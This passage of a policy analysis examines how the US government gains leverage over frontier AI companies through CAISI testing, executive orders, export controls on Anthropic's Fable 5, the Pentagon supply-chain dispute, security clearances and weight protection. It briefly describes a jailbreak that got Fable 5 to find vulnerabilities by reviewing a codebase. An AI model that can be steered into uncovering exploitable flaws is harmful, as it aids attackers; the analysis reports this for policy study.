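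Another difficulty for their plan is that CAISI needs companies' goodwill to do its job as long as they can choose whether to take part. It may therefore hesitate to publish a finding that embarrasses a company, and outsiders can't easily tell when this happens.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI has proposed making part of the arrangement compulsory. Its June 2 policy blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), calls for a law requiring CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release. Developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they had responded. They would also have to undergo yearly audits and protect unreleased model weights from theft.

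CAISI would recommend changes but have no power to approve or block a release. It would have a deadline set by law, and if it missed the deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the company could go ahead without penalty. If CAISI's budget stayed at its 2025 level, this might happen often. However, OpenAI proposes that Congress first fund CAISI properly and then add duties gradually.

The blueprint opens with the principle that elected governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules for AI, but it leaves each deployment decision to the developer. These positions are compatible if government makes general rules and companies apply them, as happens in many industries. They conflict when CAISI finds a model dangerous and the developer disagrees. Under OpenAI's plan, the public would learn of the disagreement, but the company could still release the model and face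 any resulting liability. Publicity would restrain a company worried about its reputation or government contracts more than one desperate to catch up with a rival.

The same law would override state laws on the risks it covered. OpenAI would thus accept compulsory federal testing and get a single set of rules in return.

### The testing agreements with CAISI

The existing agreements are much looser. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums of understanding that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to models for testing before their public release. The Trump administration turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025. xAI also signed a memorandum under the Biden administration, but Egan and colleagues could not establish how much it or Google was sharing in practice. They judged that the agreements had worked so far, but that companies had taken part unevenly and any of them could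 stop participating.

In 2026, the Commerce Department announced on a web page that xAI, Google and Microsoft had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in voluntary evaluation, but it took the page down shortly afterwards. The Cairo Review attributes the removal to disagreements in Washington over how to respond to Anthropic's Mythos model without a clear legal framework.

The agreements count as voluntary partnership because no law requires companies to sign them. The pressure to take part is harder to measure. According to The Cairo Review, several AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects early access to advanced models and continuous consultation around major launches. A company can lawfully refuse, but the same government buys its products, approves its exports and influences its supply of chips and electricity. The industry had also already seen from Anthropic's dispute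 with the Pentagon that refusing officials' requests could harm a company.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump first tried to set general terms for early access in late May, but the White House abruptly postponed the signing of his executive order after inviting leading AI executives to attend (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2, the day OpenAI published its blueprint.

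The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework and a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The process has three steps for a developer that takes part:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
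2. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives the model. The government must protect the company's secrets and intellectual property.
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that will have early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The length of access was disputed. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14. The 30-day limit suggests that companies could still bargain over the terms, although they didn't get everything they wanted.

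The order gives the government access and a share in one release decision, the choice of early partners. It explicitly does not authorize compulsory licensing or advance approval of new models. The Cairo Review calls the result state access without formal state control. The order also gives the most important role to an intelligence agency. CNAS and OpenAI both wanted CAISI to lead, but the NSA decides which models are covered, and CAISI's parent agency is one of several bodies to consult. A developer may find it harder to contest a judgment based on classified tests than one based on published standards.

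Two provisions limit how much the order protects companies. The sentence on licensing establishes only that the section on frontier models doesn't create a licensing power, so it doesn't stop officials from using a power they already have. A later provision preserves every authority that other laws give federal departments, including the Commerce Department's authority over exports.

### The restriction of Fable 5

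The Commerce Department used that authority ten days later, on June 12, when it directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. The directive covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to turn off both models for all customers to be sure of complying, presumably because it couldn't check every user's citizenship.

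In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known use of export controls of its kind. Export law usually restricts sending goods and technical knowledge to other countries. It suits this purpose because it treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, wherever that person is.

The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that the technique had uncovered a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every developer would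 stop all new frontier releases.

That argument depends on the standard officials applied. If they would act against any model with a narrow jailbreak, Anthropic is right about the consequences. But they may have thought that even a narrow jailbreak was too dangerous in a model this capable. Anthropic's reply would then depend on its claim that the jailbreak revealed only capabilities that other models also had. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published the evidence others would need to check it.

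The export restriction lasted 18 days. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that the Commerce Department lifted it on June 30 after reviewing the security concerns. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* adds that the department dropped its license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the previous two weeks working with the company. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

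The suspension wasn't voluntary, since Anthropic treated the directive as legally binding. The later commitments are harder to classify. Anthropic could lawfully have refused them, but its most advanced public model would probably have stayed offline. The company and the government did cooperate in those two weeks, but the government could enforce its terms by leaving the directive in place.

The episode also weakens the argument that companies should take part in voluntary testing to avoid surprises. Anthropic says it worked with the US government for weeks before the launch to look for holes in Fable's safeguards. The government restricted the model anyway. The earlier cooperation may have shortened the restriction by helping the two sides reach a settlement quickly. The June order's framework didn't yet exist, so the case can't show whether 30 days of formal access would have prevented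 the dispute.

The government had authority over the release of two leading models for 18 days, then gave most of that authority back. It could use the same power again, so any American developer with foreign customers or staff now has to plan for the possibility of a similar letter.

### A legal power to block a release

In its statement on the directive, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block unsafe deployments, through a process set out in law that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It did not specify who would decide to block a model or how dangerous the model would have to be. OpenAI had rejected any such power for CAISI in its blueprint, published ten days earlier.

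A court could settle those details. For example, a law could let the government block a model only after showing a judge that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Under such a law, officials would have had to present their evidence before Fable 5 went offline in June 2026, and Anthropic could have answered it. If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is accurate, a judge would probably have refused to block the model, though the judge would also have heard the government's side.

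The word "imminent" would cause the most difficulty. If a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and the first serious misuse might come months later. A government that had to wait for imminent danger could win its case only after the copies had spread. A lower standard, such as a substantial risk of catastrophe, would reduce this problem but also make it easier for officials to stop a release on weak evidence.

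Even a strict standard would protect companies only if it applied to every way the government can block a model. Commerce stopped Fable 5 with export controls, without needing a court's approval first. If Congress required a judge's consent under a new AI law but left export law unchanged, officials in a hurry would have a reason to use export controls again.

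## Government contracts and support for a leading company

Under the contractor model, the government buys AI from a private company through a contract that sets what the company must deliver and what the government may do with it. The company stays in private hands and can sell to other customers. The government mainly gains access to the AI and the right to use it, but it can also direct some research by paying for a model built to its specifications.

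Unlike the voluntary testing agreements with CAISI, a contract creates duties that a court can enforce. A company that has signed can't stop delivering because it changes its mind, and a government that has accepted limits on use is supposed to respect them. Before signing, the company can reject the government's terms like any other seller, and normally the worst consequence is that the government buys from someone else. The company is compelled when it cannot refuse, or when refusing would harm it far more than losing the sale.

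### Two Moonshots: a company that asks for help

In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, a leading US company tells the government that it has passed a performance threshold amounting to AGI and asks for direct support. China has already begun its $200 billion, 12-month program. Predd and colleagues summarize six runs of the exercise.

Participants debated what was holding AI companies back, since that determined which help would be useful. They often advocated capital investment and looser energy regulation, and also saw opportunities to give companies proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. These offers would leave the government with different amounts of leverage. It could invest in installments and stop if the company broke its commitments. A power plant would be harder to take back once built. Nobody can reliably remove data from a model trained on it, so a government that wanted something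 in return for its data would need to settle the terms before handing it over.

The participants had no good way to check the technical claims that the story depended on. China's timetable implied that AGI was about a year's work away, while the American company said AGI had already arrived. A company that wants public money has a reason to define AGI by a threshold it has just passed. Girven lists credible technical verification and the ability to act on short timescales among the needs that came up across the six runs. These two needs conflict because careful testing takes time that officials may think they don't have.

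The time participants thought was available depended on what they meant by AGI and whether they thought the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage. Those who expected a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual processes. They also took more seriously options that would help American AI but could destabilize relations with China. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American progress or countering China's. Those who emphasized safety would have given up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

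Participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last, which suggests that they didn't fully trust their own answers. The question also affects contract terms, because an official who believes that a few months will decide the rivalry has little patience for negotiating over audits, security or rights of use, and a company that knows this can ask for more.

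The company in the scenario asks the government for help, so participants could discuss how much to give it without having to choose between generosity and control. If the company had instead offered its AGI on the condition that the military never use it in autonomous weapons, participants who believed in a decisive first-mover advantage would have faced a harder choice. By their own reasoning, the country could not do without the model, so they would have had to accept the condition or force the company to drop it. Participants who doubted the advantage could have refused the offer and waited for a competitor to catch up. This version would have tested whether belief in a decisive lead makes officials more generous to a company or more willing to take control of it.

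### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic is a real example of a company that attached conditions to its work with the government. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled on one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025, it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

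Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it could not alter a model or shut it down once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic would have had to find out some other way and then go to court or withhold its next model.

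In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted different terms.

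Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, met Amodei on February 24, 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's capabilities and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

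These threats contradict each other as descriptions of Anthropic, because a supply-chain risk endangers national security, while the Defense Production Act threat implied that the company was essential to it. They fit together better as bargaining tactics. Exclusion hurts a company that the government can replace, while compulsion is for one that it can't, and Hegseth could make both threats without deciding which kind of company Anthropic was. In the Two Moonshots story, a single American company claims to have AGI, so a threat to stop using its model would hardly be credible.

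Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". In early March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under a 2010 law and a 2018 law. The designation excluded it from Pentagon work as a contractor or subcontractor. Yet on March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was negotiating with the company, wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to agreement.

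The Pentagon's case rests on its dependence on Anthropic. Anthropic retrains its models, and Michael argued that a company opposed to some lawful military uses could build its objections into a later version. He also said that in December Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. A commander could reasonably object to having to make that call. A weaker complaint concerned an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which media reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use, and the record contains no evidence that it tried to stop it.

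In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argued that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty about operations when it reserves control over lawful military uses, and that Judge Lin gave this too little weight.

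Anthropic argues that the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude rather than blacklist the company. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), its lawyer told appeals judges in May that Congress requires agencies to consider less intrusive measures first. The government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly and faced a "very real prospect of new red lines". That reply explains why the Pentagon would want a different supplier, but not why an ordinary change of supplier would have been too slow, especially since the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude.

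Officials also misjudged the technology. Michael's original memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government never showed how the company could do this and did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it couldn't. By the summer, the government's lawyers mainly argued that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged model in the future. Participants in Two Moonshots wanted help judging what an AI system could do, but officials in the real dispute first needed to know who could switch Claude off. They could have asked Anthropic or the Pentagon's own testers before making the designation.

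### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under the 2018 law must go directly to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Its other case, in California, covered the designation under the 2010 law, Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity.

Judge Lin suspended those measures on March 26 and ruled against nearly all of them on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticizing it, and that it had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. The 2010 law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a sensitive military system. She read this as referring to covert acts, not to a supplier openly insisting on a contract term. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on commercial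 activity.

The California court also distinguished between the government's power as a customer and its power as a sovereign. Courts give officials more latitude when they act as a customer, for example by ending a contract. The government went well beyond that role when it forbade other companies to trade with Anthropic and made a public example of it. The ruling protected Anthropic's freedom to refuse terms but left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier.

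The Washington court was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On April 8 it declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

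On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the opinions. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, read the 2018 law broadly. In his view, a supply-chain risk exists if anybody could "manipulate" how a product is built or runs and so keep it from working. This definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

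The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for advocating AI regulation. It found that any error in failing to give advance notice was harmless because Anthropic had since put its case to Hegseth and failed to persuade him.

The rulings are compatible as interpretations of two differently worded laws, and the Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The courts' views of the government's motives are harder to reconcile, though they differ partly because the courts reviewed different measures. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term is a natural reason for the Pentagon to stop using Claude. But Hegseth's announcement also covered military suppliers' unrelated uses of Claude, such as an army boot maker's accounting,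 and the refusal is a poor reason to forbid those.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington. She noted that "manipulate" appears in the 2018 law beside words such as "sabotage", and concluded that the term requires deliberate subversion and deceit. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk a designation itself.

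Her warning applies to the contractor model because every frontier AI company shapes its models through training. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. If the ability to retrain a model is enough to create the risk, the Pentagon could designate any developer it chose. The best defense of the majority is that Anthropic had also openly objected to certain lawful uses, which gave the Pentagon a specific reason for concern. But any company that negotiates limits on use has to state such an objection, so an AI supplier can avoid this reason for designation only by not asking for limits.

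CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, saw the same problem. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), it criticized the ruling for widening the definition of a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors less certain of their position.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse predicts that the full court will probably agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three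 cases are a small basis for a prediction. When Morse's article appeared on November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case, and the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

### The cost of refusing

Losing the Pentagon contract was a weak threat because the agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, its annual revenue must exceed that, and the contract could supply less than 5 percent of it. The true share is probably much smaller. If revenue were $20 billion, the share would be at most 0.5 percent. Amodei's offers to help the Pentagon find another supplier make sense given how little revenue the contract supplied.

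The broader measures threatened to cost Anthropic at least 20 times as much as losing the contract, because they also affected its other customers. Suppose a manufacturer earns $1 billion a year from the Pentagon and pays Anthropic $5 million for Claude. If it must choose between them, it will drop Claude, even if Claude is the best product available and the manufacturer agrees with Anthropic about surveillance. The Pentagon can put thousands of companies in this position at once without spending anything.

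Something like this began in March, when more than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons or surveillance. Anthropic expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients if the measures stood.

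These estimates come from a company seeking an injunction, although the government didn't rebut them. Government lawyers instead pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Judge Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had already suspended the measures challenged in her court. However, the designation under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout those months. The growth suggests that Anthropic could withstand exclusion from Pentagon work, and that the main danger came from the ban on trade with everyone who supplies the Pentagon.

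The harm from a designation depends on how broadly customers think it applies. Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic said that a designation under the 2010 law could cover only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. The government eventually took a similar position. It acknowledged that defense contractors may still use Anthropic's products commercially, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley.

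A contractor may nonetheless find it simpler to drop Claude than to prove that none of its Pentagon work depends on it. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* to assess whether to stop using Anthropic products entirely. If a contractor does stop, the designation affects even work that the law doesn't cover.

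Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity was the most damaging threat and had the least legal support, but it stood for almost four weeks before Judge Lin suspended it. Anthropic had the money and lawyers to hold out that long. A developer with a few months of cash left, or in the middle of fundraising, might have accepted the Pentagon's terms in the first week.

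## Security clearances, secrecy and the protection of model weights

When a company does classified work for the US government, officials decide which of its employees may see secret information. They can also exclude a company from this work because of who owns or manages it. The government doesn't need to own a share in the company to do either. Any scenario in which company engineers and intelligence officers work on the same model depends on this system, even if the text never mentions clearances.

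### How clearance works

A company needs a facility clearance before its employees can see classified information. It can't apply for one itself, so a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it, normally because a contract or bid requires that access. The eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, lists the conditions in *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*. The company must operate in the United States under US law, have a record of honest dealing, and pose no "unacceptable risk" in the judgment of the agency in charge. Its senior manager and two security officers must hold personal clearances.

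Foreign ownership can prevent a company from getting a security clearance. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, says the test is whether a foreign interest has the power to influence the company in a way that could expose secrets or harm its classified work. That power might come from shares or from a right to choose a director, and it counts even if it has never been used. The company can still qualify if it agrees to limits on the investor's influence. An AI developer that had raised billions from a foreign state fund might therefore have to renegotiate the fund's rights before it could get a clearance.

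An employee must meet three conditions to access classified information, according to the eCFR. The government must find the employee eligible after a background investigation, the employee must sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the job must require that particular information. The last condition, known as "need to know", means that a Top Secret clearance doesn't give someone access to every Top Secret file. The company may request clearances only for the minimum number of people it needs, and it may not build up a reserve of cleared staff.

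Only US citizens qualify for a security clearance. *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, from DCSA, the Pentagon agency that runs most clearances, describes the one exception, a "limited access authorization". It covers foreigners with rare skills that a specific contract urgently needs, when no suitable citizen is readily available. It allows access no higher than Secret, excludes intelligence information and ends with the project.

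Official waiting times for clearances depend on which cases are counted. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) covers the whole federal government and, until recently, counted only the fastest 90 percent of cases. In January to March 2026, those cases took about 148 days for the tier that includes Top Secret, against a target of 75, and 85 days for the tier that includes Secret, against a target of 40. DCSA's newer figures, which cover contractors' employees and average all cases, are 243 days for Top Secret and 197 for Secret, according to the trade site ClearanceJobs.

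An AI company should expect waits closer to the longer figures, because its employees would apply as contractors and some of their cases would be slow. Officials can give citizens, but not foreigners, temporary access sooner. If an American company applied for Top Secret clearances on the first day of China's 12-month program in Two Moonshots, its average applicant would be cleared with about four months of the program left.

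### What the scenarios need security for

The most obvious purpose of security measures is to protect model weights from theft. In RAND's The New '90s, the American lead depends on cybersecurity measures the government imposes on companies. A rival that copied the weights would erase that lead at once, so the measures would have to stop the best state hackers.

Stopping a determined state from stealing model weights may be impossible without government help, according to a RAND finding cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). A 2024 RAND report set out five security levels for model weights and recommended measures for each. A later RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), found that the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on a mixture of standards, including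 the 2024 report.

The companies had used the report as a reference without adopting a common standard, and they still differed on which capabilities should trigger stronger security. Mitch and colleagues also compared 126 measures from the middle three levels with existing government and industry standards. Several measures, including vetting investors and monitoring who interacts with the weights, had no detailed standard.

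Clearances address only part of the problem, since a background check on an employee doesn't stop a hacker in another country. Cleared companies also make mistakes. GAO counts 815 security violations that were open at some point in fiscal year 2025, in a program with more than 12,500 cleared facilities. Most involved classified information ending up on an unclassified system. Contractors reported most violations themselves, so the count probably misses many that nobody noticed.

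Security clearances can also let company staff see intelligence about who is trying to steal from them. One industry expert told RAND that the government shares too much technical data that companies can get elsewhere, and too few assessments that would help executives decide what to spend on security. Officials could clear some employees, or they could write "tearlines", summaries that leave out sensitive sources. Clearances allow a fuller discussion but require a secure room and limit whom the employee can tell afterwards. A tearline can reach the whole security team, including foreign nationals, though an executive may find it less persuasive without the evidence behind it.

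Security rules also affect what officials can learn about the models, but the usual obstacle is the company's own secrecy. Mitch and colleagues propose that government "red teams", which imitate attackers, use classified knowledge of Chinese and Russian methods to test AI companies' defenses. These teams can be more patient than commercial ones. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, once spent eight months testing a single civilian agency. A developer might still refuse such a test for fear of exposing its intellectual property or inviting regulation.

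Under the classified capability testing in President Trump's June 2026 order, a company can give officials full access to its model and then be unable to tell most of the people who built it what the officials found.

### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues compared four ways for the government to promote security at AI developers. They studied seven existing sets of rules, including those for nuclear plants, chemical facilities and health records, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

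| Option | How it binds companies | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new law covers every high-risk developer | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers must comply to sell to the government | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Joining is voluntary, but members must follow the rules | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nothing is binding | Low | Low |

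Compulsory standards cover the most companies and could be strict enough to protect against foreign states. But they could also slow research, keep small firms out of the market and help Chinese competitors that face no similar rules. Companies might do only what the standards require, and the government might lack the expertise to keep the standards current. Under the voluntary options, developers will stay out if the rules are too demanding.

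These ratings are judgments based on other industries, and the "high" for compulsory standards depends on the regulator knowing what to demand. The study advises policymakers to choose an option based on how dangerous they think AI is and whether they think market incentives are enough.

The study discusses clearances for AI researchers under the fourth option, which it describes as imposing "no burdens on developers". Yet it lists considerable drawbacks to vetting, including the loss of foreign-born researchers, delays from an existing backlog, intrusions on privacy and false alarms from outdated records. These descriptions are consistent only if companies can refuse vetting. If the government made clearances a condition of something a developer needed, such as a large contract, this option would interfere with the company's hiring more than many regulations do.

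### Whether clearance amounts to control

Classifying a model arguably gives the government control over a company without changing who owns it, because everyone who works on the model needs the government's approval. The company chooses whom to put forward, but if officials suspend or revoke somebody's eligibility, it must cut off that person's access immediately. Researchers can't publish classified results, and because their nondisclosure agreements are with the government, changing employers doesn't release them. Customers without clearances can't use the model, so officials also control its release. They can also invalidate the company's own clearance, which stops it from bidding for new classified contracts.

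All of this depends on the model being classified, and a commercial model normally isn't. The clearance system protects government information that contractors receive or develop. A company that trains a model with its own money and data can stay outside the system by declining classified work. The wartime atomic program, by contrast, put nearly a whole field of research under secrecy. Clearance rules also mostly restrict work. An official can use them to remove a researcher from a project but not to make the company start one.

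Participants in Two Moonshots considered giving companies classified data as one form of help. If a company trained its main model on that data, the model might reproduce secrets, so officials would have good reason to classify its weights. The company would then be giving the government a say over its hiring, publications and customers in exchange for better data.

The government can also use export controls to exclude people from a private model. The order against Fable 5 shut out Anthropic's own foreign employees, which supports the broader claim that security rules can determine who works on a model without a change of ownership. But that order was a brief emergency measure, while clearance rules would apply for as long as the classified work continued.

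Secrecy also removes outside critics, who often find problems that developers miss. Hastings-Woodhouse addresses this problem in the extreme case, where the US government has centralized AGI development under its direct control. She proposes that technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a capability on a prescribed list. Staff who think the project is unsafe could file a formal dissent through a representative who keeps them anonymous, and the project would have to record and resolve the complaint. A board of technical experts, with authority from Congress, could refuse to approve the training of a new model.

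For emergencies, she suggests a channel modeled on CRITIC, an American alert system set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. She also wants a response plan ready in case somebody steals the weights.

These measures would help leaders hear bad news quickly. They are weaker than publication, because most of the people who receive the warnings work for the project or the government that wants it to succeed. An outside scientist who could show that a safety test was flawed would never see the test. The board's independence would therefore matter a great deal.

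### A company with many foreign researchers

Clearance rules would disrupt an AI company more if fewer of its staff were citizens. Mitch and colleagues list the loss of foreign talent as a downside but don't estimate its size, so any figure has to start from an assumption. Data on where staff were born isn't enough to estimate the loss, because immigrants who have become citizens can obtain clearances.

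Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers and engineers, half of them born abroad, and 40 percent of those born abroad have become US citizens. The 300 who are not citizens could not get a clearance. That number would be 150 if 30 percent of the staff were born abroad and half of them had become citizens, or 500 if two-thirds were born abroad and a quarter of them had become citizens. These shares are guesses, but even 150 people would be too many for limited access authorizations, which the government reserves for rare cases.

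Clearance requirements would affect a larger share of teams than of individual staff. If 30 percent of staff are ineligible and they are spread at random, only about 17 percent of five-person teams and 3 percent of ten-person teams consist entirely of citizens. Even if only 15 percent are ineligible, more than half of five-person teams include somebody who can't be cleared. A company that classified its main research would have to break up most of its teams.

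The usual reply is that a company can keep its classified work in a separate team. Cleared citizens adapt a finished model for the military or an intelligence agency, while everyone else keeps building the commercial version. Google and Microsoft already handle classified information, and Anthropic supplied a version of Claude to national-security customers without closing its other research to foreigners. This works well when the classified team takes models from the rest of the company and has to send little back.

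Separating secret work from open work is less effective when cleared staff learn something that uncleared staff need. For example, cleared staff might learn from an intelligence report how a foreign agency plans to corrupt the model's training data, but the engineer who wrote the relevant code is Canadian and has no clearance. Her colleagues can tell her what to change but not why, so she can't judge whether her fix stops the attack. A tearline, a version of the report that leaves out the most sensitive details, might give her enough information if officials agree to write one in time.

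Using separate teams for classified work would not help if the government wanted to classify the main model, as it might after deciding that the model was a decisive military asset. Nearly everyone who trains the model would then need a clearance. The company could not have cleared its employees who are citizens in advance, because the rules forbid keeping a reserve of cleared staff, and new applications already take months. Scenarios that move quickly from private development to a secret national effort leave out both this delay and the people who would have to stop work.

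Foreign staff would still have trouble getting access to intelligence, but protecting the weights from insiders doesn't require classification. Mitch and colleagues describe a background check without a formal clearance, which could screen for links to foreign intelligence services and might cover non-citizens, but would need new legal authority. The government would share what it found, and the company would decide whether to hire the person or restrict their access. In another version, the government would tell the company only whether the person passed, much as it once screened chemical plant workers against its terrorism watchlist. That program found at least ten people with suspected terrorist links. Either check could make theft harder. The company would still make staffing decisions, unless the law also barred anyone who failed from working on the model.

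## The Manhattan Project comparison

Contracts and clearances leave AI development spread among competing companies. A government-run project would combine it into one program under state direction, regardless of who owned the participating firms. People who propose or predict such a project usually compare it to the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs.

### The wartime project

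President Roosevelt gave the bomb tentative approval in January 1942, and the Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District to build it. Stine (2009) describes what followed in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a study for Congress. The Army built a design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Nobody was sure which production method would work, so the Army pursued two bomb fuels at once, with uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium plants at Hanford, Washington. The project employed well over 100,000 people and tested its first bomb in July 1945.

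Private companies did much of this work. The government lacked the industrial skills to make plutonium, and according to the Nuclear Museum, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, already knew the chemical and munitions company DuPont. DuPont helped the Army set the criteria for choosing the Hanford site, and Union Carbide ran operations at Oak Ridge. But the government owned the plants. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work* says the department, which descends from the Army's organization, still owns the federal property at most of the major sites.

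The government owned the plants and the bombs, directed the research, kept custody of the results and decided how to use them. DuPont and Union Carbide worked as contractors under state command and kept their shareholders and other businesses. The government did not nationalize an existing industry, because nobody had been making atomic bombs before the Army started. A government that wanted to do the same with AI would be dealing with private companies that already had laboratories, models and customers.

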